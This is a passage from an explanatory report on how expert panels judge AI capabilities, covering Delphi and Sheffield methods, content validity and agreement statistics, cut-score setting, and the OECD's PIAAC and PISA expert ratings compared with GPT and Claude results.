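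The Sheffield method relies on discussion the most. A facilitator leads the experts towards a consensus, usually in one room. This suits complicated questions and mixed professions, because the experts can explain their terms and defer to whoever knows most about a point. The method also carries the greatest social risks. Experts may keep doubts to themselves to preserve harmony, which is called groupthink. They may also talk each other into a more extreme position than they started with. Agreement can then make everyone overconfident. A good facilitator reduces these risks by drawing in quiet experts, withholding their own views, and not ending the discussion too early.

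The OECD's 2016 pilot, a two-day meeting of 11 computer scientists, was close to this method. It was expensive and left the experts little time to think individually about the 113 questions. For most of its later studies, the OECD used a modified Delphi method in which experts rated the questions privately online and then discussed the results in a video meeting. The meeting was important because sometimes only one or two experts knew of a system that could do a task. But people who explain their ratings in a meeting are no longer anonymous, so this design protects less against conformity than a standard Delphi does. None of the experts went back to revise their answers, so there was also no second set of private ratings.

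### Who agrees to take part

In 2022 the OECD tested whether it could recruit a much larger panel, this time to rate AI on PISA science questions. It first asked its core experts, the small group that had worked with the project from the beginning, to recommend others. It found more names on the websites of laboratories and other organisations and in lists of conference attendees. It contacted 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries and recruited graduate students separately.

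| Group | Contacted | Answered the first e-mail | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by core experts | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Found by the OECD team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | Unknown | 19 | 15 |

The team randomly divided the 44 experienced scientists who replied into four groups of 11. It offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, another both, and the last group neither. The combined offer worked best of the four. More than half of those offered only the fee completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The group offered neither also had a low response rate. The graduate students, who were all offered EUR 250, had the highest completion rate of any group, at 79%.

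Each group had only 11 people, so one person changes a group's response rate by nine percentage points. The difference between the fee and co-authorship is therefore more convincing than the extra benefit of offering both. The trial also could not show whether money would have persuaded the 126 scientists who never replied, because the first e-mail did not mention the incentives. Overall, only 18 of the 170 experienced scientists, or 11%, completed the survey.

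The 33 new participants worked alone, yet their ratings were similar to those of the 12 core experts, who had met to discuss the questions. The OECD concluded that more experts did not add value and chose to rely on small groups. This agrees with Rowe and Wright's advice to use five to 20 people. They cite two experiments with Delphi panels of three to 11 members, neither of which found a clear effect of panel size on accuracy.

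A simple formula shows why large panels can bring so little. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error of n experts is

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / n].

If the experts' errors are independent, going from 12 experts to 33 reduces the variance of their average judgement by 64%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the reduction is only 13%, because adding people does not remove the errors they share. Experts who read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks probably share many errors, so a panel may gain more from one member with a different background than from several similar ones.

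The similar ratings in the OECD's trial are weak evidence that an independently recruited panel would agree with the core experts, because the new participants were not very different from those experts. Of the 33 new participants, 15 were graduate students and 13 were people whom the core experts had recommended.

Recommendation can also skew a panel towards men. Participants in Hemming and colleagues' study named 85 men and 37 women as experts on the reef, and 37 men and 31 women as people who were not considered experts but might have some insight. The OECD's list had 111 men and 59 women. It may also have been hard to recruit people from AI companies, since Baret and colleagues note that commercial secrecy makes many of them reluctant to take part. A panel without them would lack the people who know most about unreleased systems.

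Baret and colleagues nevertheless see the trial as evidence that referrals are valuable, because 77% of the experienced scientists who replied had been recommended. But 70% of those contacted had also been recommended, and the difference in response rates between recommended and other scientists was not statistically significant. Organisers may therefore lose little by searching more widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 participants, combined recommendations with direct invitations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form, and screened everyone for relevant experience or research.

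## How is the fit between a test item and an ability scored?

Every panel needs a form for its members to fill in and a rule for turning their answers into a result. Educational and occupational testing have had both for decades, because test developers routinely ask experts whether a question belongs in a test. Most of these forms and rules also work for AI benchmarks, but some depend on the test-taker being a person.

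### The item-by-ability matrix

In the basic form, each expert fills in a table with a row for each item and a column for each ability, scoring every cell on a stated scale. Psychometricians, who specialise in measuring mental attributes, call the table a Q-matrix when its entries are 1 (the item needs the ability) or 0 (it does not).

Here is how one imaginary expert might rate three questions from earlier sections. On this scale, 0 means the ability is not needed, 1 means it helps, and 2 means nobody could answer the question without it.

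| Item | Visual processing | Comprehension | Quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the packaged bottles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Work out burglaries after a rise of half | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Find the lowest bar in a chart | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The ratings depend on how organisers word the question. If they ask what the bottles item measures, an assessment specialist may well put 0 under visual processing, since nearly all adults can see the bottles. If they ask what any test-taker must be able to do, the rating is 2. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) favours the second question. It argues that experts can judge what a task demands of any agent, human or artificial, more reliably than they can judge whether current AI can do it. Ratings of demands also stay usable when a new model comes out.

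Filling in the matrix takes a lot of work. According to *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026), developers often combine expert ratings and committee discussion with think-aloud sessions, in which people describe their thoughts as they solve an item. They then check the matrix against real answers. For MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and Hernández-Orallo's 14 abilities, each expert would have to fill in 168,448 cells. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes manual work on this scale as difficult to sustain as benchmarks grow. Rating whole benchmarks reduces the work. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, where they linked 328 benchmarks to 14 abilities. That takes only 4,592 cells, but each rating must cover both the easy and hard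 items in a benchmark.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) kept the individual items but had a language model fill in the matrix for 35 mathematical abilities. Experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and a random 10% of the matrix entries. The researchers then estimated each ability in 41 AI models, counting an item towards an ability only if the matrix linked the two. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the estimates correlated strongly with accuracy on the linked items in at least two of three benchmarks. The weak results came from abilities with fewer than ten items.

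That check is lenient because the estimates and the accuracy figures both come from answers to the same benchmark. Comparing estimates from different benchmarks is a stricter check. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for all three pairs of benchmarks. However, correlations like these could appear even if the matrix were partly wrong, because some models are stronger overall than others.

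### Eight votes out of ten

Once several experts have filled in the matrix, the organisers have to decide which links to keep. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple statistic for this in 1975, the content validity ratio. Experts rate each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts choose "essential", the ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

The content validity ratio is 1 when everyone chooses "essential", 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does. In a mapping, organisers can calculate it for each cell, with n as the number of experts who consider the ability essential to answering the item.

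If eight of ten experts rate an item essential, Lawshe's content validity ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. Lawshe published a table of minimum values for deciding whether a ratio is higher than chance would explain. The minimum for ten experts is 0.62, so 0.6 just fails. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, could not reproduce this table and published a new one with a minimum of 0.52, which 0.6 passes. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, rejected the new table because it left out a standard correction for approximating whole numbers of votes with a smooth curve. Their exact minimum is 0.80, or nine votes out of ten.

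The exact calculation is short. If ten experts each decided by tossing a coin, the probability of eight or more "essential" votes would be

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%.

If 10 experts voted by coin toss, the chance of nine or more votes for "essential" would be 1.1%, and the chance of eight or more would be about 5.5%, just over the conventional limit of 5%. Ayre and Scally are right about the arithmetic, but an item with eight votes is hardly worse than the limit requires. The same ratio of 0.6 passes easily on a panel of 20, where it takes 16 votes and the minimum ratio is 0.50. Beating a coin toss is also a low standard for people chosen for their expertise, so a passing ratio is only modest evidence that the ability is essential.

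The item-level content validity index (I-CVI) uses a milder criterion than the CVR. Experts rate an item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give it a 3 or 4. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, a study of a questionnaire for medical sciences students, used both statistics with a panel of ten. It required a CVR of at least 0.62 and an I-CVI of at least 0.78. An item that eight of the ten experts called "essential" and rated 3 or 4 would meet the I-CVI threshold but not the CVR threshold.

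Researchers also calculate an index for a whole test, and *The content validity index* (2006) found that they do so in two ways, often without saying which. Some average the item indices, and others calculate the share of items that every expert rated as relevant. Suppose ten experts rate a ten-item test and each objects to a different item. The first method gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.

Both statistics are calculated for one ability at a time, so an item can score well for numeracy and equally well for reading. To detect this, *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) had raters compare every item with the definition of the intended construct and with two to five definitions of neighbouring ones. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) instead had judges assign each item to one of five constructs. It subtracted the votes for the most popular wrong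 construct from the votes for the right one and divided by the number of judges. If seven of ten judges assign the burglary question to numeracy and three to reading, the result is 0.4. If the other three each choose a different construct, it is 0.6. Making judges pick one construct suits questionnaires, whose items usually measure one thing, but rating every item against every definition is better for benchmarks because their items often need several abilities.

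### Coverage of the whole ability

A test made up of relevant items can still leave out part of an ability, a problem called construct underrepresentation. The education researcher Norman Webb developed a way to check for this in school tests. Reviewers compare a test with the state's standards, which describe what students should learn, and with the more specific objectives under each standard. In *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments*, Webb (2006) applied four criteria to reading tests in Wisconsin.

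| Criterion | Minimum for each standard |
|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Six items |
| Depth of knowledge | Half of the items are at least as demanding as the objective they match |
| Range of knowledge | Half of the objectives have an item |
| Balance of representation | An index of 0.7, where 1 means that the items are spread evenly |

Reviewers rate depth of knowledge from Level 1, such as recalling a fact from a text, to Level 4, such as analysing several sources in an extended project. The balance index is

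1 − ½ × Σ |1/O − h(k)/H|,

where O is the number of objectives with at least one item, h(k) is the number of items for objective k, and H is the total number of items. If 16 of 20 items match one objective and four other objectives have one item each, the index is 0.4, well below the minimum.

The eight reviewers found two main problems with the third-grade test. About 25 items matched the standard on analysing text, but most of them were at Level 2, while all of that standard's objectives require Level 3. Only three items matched the standard on evaluating and extending text. Webb concluded that at least seven of the test's 62 items needed replacing.

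A panel can use the same criteria for a benchmark by treating an ability as the standard and its parts as the objectives. MMLU-Pro's lack of proof problems would then lower its rating for range as a test of mathematical ability. Webb's reviewers also flag items whose main difficulty comes from something the item isn't meant to test, which Webb calls a "source of challenge" problem.

The minimums are conventions. *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments* calls the acceptable levels pragmatic decisions and leaves open how much alignment is good enough. Webb estimated that, under certain assumptions, two equivalent tests with six items each would classify about 63% of students the same way, compared with 50% by coin toss. Benchmarks with thousands of items can easily meet the six-item minimum, so depth and range are likely to be more informative for them.

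### From scores to levels

A matrix shows which abilities a test draws on, but not what level of ability a score represents. Test developers link scores to levels by setting cut scores, the lowest scores that count as reaching each level.

The most common approach is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Zieky and Perie explain it in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. Judges picture a borderline test-taker, someone who knows just enough to reach the level. For each item, they estimate the probability that this person would answer correctly, or how many of 100 such people would. A judge's cut score is the sum of their probabilities. For a test of five items, estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 give a cut score of 3.1. The organisers then average the judges' cut scores. Ricker, who reviewed the method, uses the spread between judges to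 measure the uncertainty.

Many judges find it hard to estimate so many probabilities. The bookmark method, which 31 US states adopted within a decade of its introduction in 1996, gives them an easier task. *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006) describes the steps. The organisers print the items in order of difficulty, which they calculate from real test-takers' answers. Each judge reads from the easiest item onwards and places a bookmark where a borderline test-taker's chance of success would fall below 67%. The judges compare bookmarks, discuss the items in between, and place their bookmarks again, usually for three rounds. The median bookmark sets the cut score.

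The choice of 67% affects the result. In the statistical model behind the method, leaving out guessing, a person of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty and a shows how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. For P to be two-thirds, θ has to be b + 0.69/a. For P to be one-half, it only has to equal b. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100 points, and with a equal to 1, the same bookmark therefore gives a cut score 69 points higher under the two-thirds rule. In principle, judges who worked with a 50% rule would place their bookmarks later to compensate, but Lin regards the choice of probability, and how well panellists understand it, as unresolved problems.

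### When the test-taker is a machine

Both methods rely on knowledge about people. Teachers can picture a borderline student because they have met many students who only just passed, but nobody has comparable experience of borderline machines. However, a panel rarely needs to imagine a machine's answers, because someone can usually run the machine on the test. The simplest solution is to set the cut score for people and see whether the machine reaches it. Reaching it would show that the machine gets as many answers right as a borderline person, but not that it can do the same things.

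For people, reaching a cut score also implies success on much easier items, as with the PIAAC levels. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested whether this holds for language models. They gave 18 models multiple-choice questions in reading, history and economics, and compared each model's confidence in the right answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The two matched best on one set of reading questions for learners of English, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for fourth-graders, certain models were more confident about the items that children found harder.

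These were open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Current systems would miss fewer of the questions, but the ones they miss would not necessarily be the ones people find hardest. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. A panel therefore cannot assume that a machine at Level 3 has mastered everything at Levels 1 and 2.

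The 67% rule also means something different for a machine. Säuberli and colleagues found that most of the models, especially the largest, put almost all their probability on a single answer. Such a model could score 67% on a group of similar items by almost always answering the same two-thirds correctly and the rest incorrectly.

A panel could reorder the items by how difficult they are for machines, but the levels would then lose their connection to human performance, which is the reason for using a human test. It could instead keep the human order and publish the machine's results at every level, so readers can see any unexpected failures on easy items. Any panel that describes AI in levels, as the OECD does, faces this problem.

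### Agreement between experts

Organisers usually report how often the experts agreed, but a simple percentage can mislead. If nearly every item needs reading comprehension, two experts who habitually answer "needed" will agree most of the time without looking closely at the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)).

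Here p(o) is the share of items on which two experts agree, and p(e) is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each expert gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, experts A and B judge whether each of 100 items needs two abilities.

| | Comprehension | Quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both say needed | 88 | 45 |
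| Only A says needed | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says needed | 5 | 5 |
| Both say not needed | 2 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

Raw agreement is the same for both abilities. But for comprehension, each expert says "needed" for 93 items, so chance alone would produce 87% agreement (0.93² + 0.07²). The experts agree on only two of the 12 items that at least one of them considers answerable without comprehension. The low kappa does not prove that they judge comprehension poorly, because the sample has few items that could test whether they can tell the difference. Organisers can fix this by including more items that clearly do not need the ability, or they can at least publish the full table of answers.

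The same effect appears in real data. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed on 92.8 to 96.4% of short answers in English, while kappa ranged from 0.773 to 0.897.

Kappa compares two raters who have both rated every item. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works for any number of raters and allows gaps, which is useful when panellists skip items outside their field. Its formula is

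α = 1 − D(o) / D(e),

where D(o) is the disagreement observed and D(e) is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were paired at random. Alpha can also take account of the size of a disagreement. On the three-point scale in the matrix above, organisers could square the differences, so that ratings of 0 and 2 count as four times the disagreement of ratings of 1 and 2. With simple yes-or-no answers, alpha is close to kappa: 0.24 and 0.80 in the invented example.

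Neither statistic can replace Lawshe's content validity ratio. As Wilson and colleagues point out, kappa measures agreement in general, while the ratio measures agreement that an item is essential. If ten experts all call an ability unnecessary, they agree perfectly, but the ratio is −1.

High agreement also does not show that the experts are right, because they may all make the same mistake. Lin cites evidence that Angoff judges typically overestimate how well people will do on difficult items and underestimate how well they will do on easy ones. Lin still gives the bookmark method full marks for identifying the "true standard", mainly because the cut scores of separate groups differ little. This seems too generous, since the groups see the same ordered items and receive similar training. Zieky and Perie deny that a true cut score exists and recommend checking judges' estimates against the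 results of real test-takers.

The equivalent check for a mapping is to change one demand of an item and see whether the machine's result changes. For example, organisers could replace the photograph in the bottles item with a typed list of bottles.

### How weights carry through

Organisers often combine several benchmark scores into one ability score by taking a weighted average. The more strongly the panel thinks a benchmark draws on the ability, the more weight it gets.

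In an invented example, an AI system scores 90, 60 and 30 on three reasoning benchmarks. One panel gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

- First panel: 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 75
- Second panel: 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 51

The system gave the same answers in both cases. The totals differ by 24 points because the second panel moved a weight of 0.4 from the first benchmark to the third, where the system's score is 60 points lower. A system that scores 60 on all three benchmarks would get a total of 60 from both panels, so it would rank below the uneven system under the first panel's weights and above it under the second's. Disagreements about weights matter most for systems with uneven results, so organisers should publish the individual benchmark scores and show how the total changes under other reasonable weights.

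The calculation also treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another, although 30% on a very hard benchmark may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Setting cut scores for each benchmark and then combining the resulting levels reduces this problem but introduces the difficulties of setting levels for machines.

A weighted average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Zieky and Perie call this compensatory scoring and contrast it with conjunctive scoring, where a test-taker must pass every part separately. Their example is a test for English learners, where excellent reading should not make up for an inability to speak. If the third benchmark covered something that every use of the ability requires, a panel could set a minimum of 50 on each benchmark, and the uneven system would fail under either set of weights.

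## How well did experts judge AI on tests made for people?

Between 2016 and 2022, the OECD asked experts to rate AI on literacy and numeracy questions from PIAAC, science questions from PISA, and tasks from occupational exams. The experts judged only whether AI could answer each question and did not fill in an item-by-ability matrix. The OECD relied on each test's definition of what its questions measure, so a "yes" on a numeracy question counted as evidence of numeracy.

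Nobody had built an AI system for these tests, so the experts had to imagine one. In the first two studies, the OECD told them to assume that a research team would have one year and USD 1 million to adapt techniques already described in the literature. It later relaxed this limit after experts objected that the sum was unrealistic.

| Study | Experts | Questions | Possible answers | Assumed effort |
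|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAAC, May 2016 | 11 computer scientists | 57 literacy, 56 numeracy, plus problem solving | Yes, Maybe, No | One year, USD 1 million |
| PIAAC, December 2021 | 11, including six from 2016 | 57 literacy, 56 numeracy | Confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, or "Don't know" | One year, USD 1 million |
| PIAAC numeracy, September 2022 | Four specialists in mathematical reasoning | 56 numeracy | Same as in 2021 | A major commercial project |
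| PISA science, 2022 | 12 core experts, then 33 new ones | 20 science | Confidence, on a continuous scale for the new experts | A major commercial project |

### The 2016 pilot

In the pilot, some experts answered "Maybe" when they did not know, and others when they meant a hesitant yes. With the Maybes left out and the majority deciding each question, the experts thought AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions and about 80% of the numeracy questions. These figures follow the method of the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, which recalculated the pilot's results to compare them with the next study.

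The original analysis, Elliott's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), averaged the ratings instead and combined them with survey data on workers in OECD countries. He concluded that 62% of workers used literacy, numeracy or computer problem solving every day at a level that computers were close to reproducing. Only 13% used these skills daily at a higher level, and the other 25% did not use them daily. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the ratings, and the next study raised doubts about the ratings for numeracy.

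### Agreement on literacy, disagreement on numeracy

In December 2021, the OECD repeated the exercise as an online survey followed by a four-hour discussion. This time, experts rated their confidence that AI could carry out each task, so 25% meant that AI probably could not do it, not that it would succeed a quarter of the time. The OECD counted 0% and 25% as no votes and 75% and 100% as yes votes, and usually left out the 50% ratings.

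By majority vote, the experts judged that AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. The increase is plausible, because large pre-trained language models had transformed the field since 2018. The experts expected AI to do better on questions that people find easier, answering 100% of the easiest questions, 93% at Level 2 and around 70% above that. Their individual averages ranged from 46% to 100%, but at least two-thirds of those who gave a definite answer agreed on 48 of the 57 questions.

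In numeracy, the majority of experts thought that AI could answer about two-thirds of the questions. That was 14 percentage points lower than in 2016, although AI had presumably not become worse at mathematics in those five years. The two-thirds figure includes ratings from four specialists the OECD added in 2022. Of the 15 experts, five gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four between 80% and 100%.

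The OECD counted the questions on which experts reached two-thirds agreement, first weighting all yes and no votes equally and then giving hesitant votes less weight.

| Method of counting | Literacy (57 questions) | Numeracy (56 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| All votes equal | 48 | 18 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 30 | 3 |

Under the second method, a rating of 75% counts as three-quarters of a yes. Suppose seven of ten experts vote yes and three are certain that the answer is no. With equal votes, yes has 70% and passes the two-thirds threshold. If five of the seven gave a rating of 75% and the other two were certain, yes has only 2 + 5 × 0.75 = 5.75 votes. That is less than two-thirds of the total, whether the total is 10 votes or the 8.75 left after weighting.

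Only 12% of the experts' ratings in numeracy were "Maybe" or "Don't know", compared with 20% in literacy. Many of the numeracy experts were confident but disagreed.

On numeracy questions, the experts' majorities were barely larger than chance would produce. About 13 experts gave a definite answer to a typical question, and the majority contained 62% of them on average. If 13 people voted by tossing coins, the larger side would contain 61% on average. On literacy questions, about nine experts gave a definite answer, and the average majority was 78%, compared with 64% for coin tosses. Many of the numeracy experts rated nearly every question the same way, so they were not guessing. But the optimists and pessimists about AI largely cancelled each other out, so one or two people often decided the result.

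The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) nevertheless used these majorities to compare AI with the workforce. It estimated that 27 to 44% of workers use numeracy daily and are no more proficient than AI. Oddly, the comparison behind this estimate has AI answering only 67% of the easiest questions, while an adult at Level 2 would answer 89%. AI may really have had trouble with easy questions that include pictures, such as the one about packaged bottles. However, the experts reached two-thirds agreement on only two of the nine easiest questions, so the 67% figure is very uncertain.

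### One system or 56?

The experts disagreed mainly because some were rating a narrow system for one question or type of question, while others were rating a general system for the whole test.

One literacy question divided the experts evenly. It shows a newspaper article on a financial topic with two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a different indicator. The test-taker must name two countries whose values on one indicator fall within a certain range, and can ignore the article. The experts agreed that charts were still difficult for AI. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar charts within the assumed budget of USD 1 million. The pessimists replied that no general system could answer arithmetic questions across graphs, images and other formats, and that building one would require breakthroughs that were not achievable within that budget.

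A numeracy question about travel expenses led to the same argument. A salesperson keeps a log of the miles she drives, and the test-taker works out her reimbursement for the last trip:

reimbursement = miles × rate per mile + fixed daily amount.

One group rated AI highly because they thought developers could fine-tune an existing question-answering system on similar tables. The other group accepted that this might work for the one question, but gave a low rating because they doubted the same system could also solve the rest of the test.

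Both groups could be right, because they were answering different questions:

- **Narrow reading:** For each item, is there some system that could answer it?
- **General reading:** Is there one system that could answer all the items?

Suppose a test has ten items, and each of ten AI systems can answer a different item and no others. On the narrow reading, AI can answer 100% of the test, while on the general reading, the best available system scores 10%.

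The instructions asked the experts to imagine a single system for each test, but this did not resolve the problem. One optimist proposed building a separate system for each type of question and adding a classifier to send every question to the right one. This would technically be a single system, but the experts recognised that it would be limited to PIAAC and that small changes to the questions could make it fail. Some pessimists went beyond the instructions and expected the system to answer similar questions that were not on the test, as a numerate person could. They were rating something close to an ability, which is much broader than the capability the optimists were rating.

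This ambiguity affected the literacy test less because most of its questions are text, and AI researchers already used benchmarks with similar tasks. But the experts were still divided in the same way. Some thought a system could find many answers by matching the wording of the question to a passage, while others expected it to interpret what the text meant. The numeracy test has more graphs, tables, maps and images, and researchers had worked less on such problems, so the experts had to imagine more.

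The ratings from the six experts who took part in both 2016 and 2021 show how much the interpretation mattered. The table gives each expert's average numeracy rating, excluding the Maybes.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |

Rus explained that he had assumed a more general system the second time, and had not concluded that AI had become worse. The average of the six rose by about 8 points, from 58% to 67%. Without Rus, it would have risen by about 24 points, from 56% to 80%. To track progress, a panel therefore needs the same members to interpret the same questions in the same way each time.

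### What better instructions changed

Baret and colleagues report that many of the original 11 experts said during the discussion how they would change their ratings, but none revised a rating afterward. The paper concludes that the experts agreed in substance about AI's capabilities even though their numbers differed. This may well be true, but the published figures come from the first ratings, so they reflect any misunderstandings that the discussion cleared up.

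The OECD then tried to remove the ambiguity for the four specialists in mathematical reasoning. It gave them nine sample questions and a description of the skills that PIAAC tests. It asked them to describe one system for the whole numeracy test before rating it, and to ignore trivial obstacles, such as having to click on an answer.

The specialists found these instructions clear, but their ratings still diverged. One rated AI very low, one rated it mostly high, and two were in between. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings fell from 35 points in the first round to 24, still well above the 14 to 17 points in the literacy and science studies. With only four specialists, the smaller spread could also be due to who took part.

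The remaining disagreement was over whether the ratings should count progress expected within a year. All four experts thought that AI could not yet solve the test but soon would. Three gave middle to high ratings because they expected a development project to succeed within a year. The fourth rated only the existing techniques, but agreed that AI would probably solve the test within a year. The OECD had asked about a system that did not exist yet, so its ratings of current AI included a short forecast. It concluded that future instructions should allow less time for development.

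The OECD's main result pooled all 15 sets of numeracy ratings from the two rounds, which was also questionable. Google's Minerva and other language models for quantitative problems appeared between December 2021 and September 2022, so the specialists had seen evidence that the original 11 experts had not.

### Science questions and occupational tasks

The PISA science study, which included the recruitment trial, used the revised instructions. Both the core experts and the new ones were more confident about easier questions.

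| Difficulty of the science questions | Core experts | New experts |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

These percentages cannot be compared with the PIAAC results, because the OECD averaged the experts' confidence here instead of taking a majority vote. An average near 50% is especially hard to interpret, because it can mean either that all the experts are unsure or that half are certain AI would succeed and half are certain it would fail.

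For the occupational study, also in 2022, the OECD took practical tasks from certification and licensing exams in fields such as nursing and product design. Experts judged AI and robotics on each whole task and on its parts, which made it easier to distinguish, for example, a failure of language from a failure of movement. The OECD had added an open question to the 2021 PIAAC study for a similar purpose, but few experts answered it.

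The occupational study had no limit on development effort, as long as the imagined system used established techniques. This avoided arguments over whether USD 1 million was enough, but it made a positive rating less informative for an employer, since the system could be far too expensive to build. The experts' ratings still varied considerably. Across the OECD's studies, agreement as measured by kappa was generally low.

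Baret and colleagues concluded that rating AI this way was expensive and produced too little numerical agreement. They also noticed that the experts kept citing results from benchmarks and other direct tests of AI. The OECD therefore began to use those results itself, with experts helping to select and interpret them.

### Were the ratings of current AI right?

The most direct check uses 16 of the PISA science questions. Before the experts rated them, researchers gave the questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that came out in March 2022, and it answered 12 correctly. If an average rating above 50% counts as a prediction that AI could answer the question, the experts were right about 11 of the 12 questions that the model answered correctly and two of the four that it missed, or 13 of the 16 overall.

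The OECD took this as evidence that experts can correctly assess current AI, but it is weak evidence, because someone who said yes to all 16 questions would have been right about 12 of them. Still, the experts' confidence seems to have been informative, since their three mistakes were on questions where they were collectively unsure, with average ratings of 47%, 55% and 62%.

A correct answer from GPT-3.5 is also stronger evidence about the experts' ratings than a wrong one. The experts were rating a system that developers had adapted to the test, while GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model, so an adapted system might have answered questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. A correct answer does show that AI could answer the question, unless the model had memorised it. It may have done so, because the OECD had published these questions years earlier. Memorisation aside, the experts' only clear mistake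 was on the question with a rating of 47%, which the model answered correctly.

In 2023, the OECD also compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 15-year-old students on larger sets of PISA questions. The results for reading and science are in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, and those for mathematics are in its paper on the comparison.

| Subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
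| Reading | 73% | 85% |
| Science | 66% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% |

Both models did better than the average student in reading and science but worse in mathematics, where students answered 51% of the questions correctly on average.

The reading results fit the experts' literacy ratings fairly well. In December 2021, the majority expected AI to answer 80% of PIAAC's literacy questions, and about a year later GPT-3.5 answered 73% of the reading questions in PISA. The 7-point gap means little because the tests differ.

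The mathematics results are much lower than the panel's estimate of two-thirds for PIAAC numeracy. GPT-3.5's 35% is above the averages of the five most pessimistic experts and far below those of the four most optimistic. The pessimists' ratings were therefore closer for a general-purpose model. But the optimists had claimed only that a team could build a system for these questions, and testing an unadapted chatbot cannot refute that. The ambiguity therefore made many of the numeracy ratings impossible to check, in addition to affecting the experts' agreement.

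### Could AI solve both tests by 2026?

In 2021, the OECD also asked the 11 experts to predict which questions AI would be able to answer in 2026. For every literacy and numeracy question, a majority said yes. The four specialists, who each gave a single rating for the whole numeracy test, made the same prediction. A forecast of 100% here means that most experts expected AI to succeed on each question, not that they expected it never to make a mistake.

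Recent results on PISA questions provide an indirect check. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) tested models on 25 multiple-choice questions, 14 in reading and 11 in mathematics, in official translations into 43 languages. They asked every question five times in each language. With the models set to reason at length, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.6% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 95.7%. In English, the scores were 100% and 96.8%.

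Scores on the nine hardest questions were lower, at 80% for Claude and 76% for GPT, but these figures average over all the settings, including some with little or no reasoning. The overall scores imply that both models did better at the highest setting. The nine questions make up 36% of the test, so even if all of Claude's errors had been on them, it would have got only 3.4 / 36 = 9% of them wrong. By the same calculation, GPT-5.1 answered at least 88% of them correctly. For text-only questions, the forecast was very nearly right.

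Questions with pictures are harder to judge, and they accounted for much of the experts' disagreement. Sapenov and Savelka left out all questions with images. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses PISA questions to relate AI performance to human populations, also keeps only those that people can answer without visual information: 32 in reading, 20 in science and 12 in mathematics. This lets researchers test models that cannot process images, but it removes much of what made PIAAC numeracy difficult for machines.

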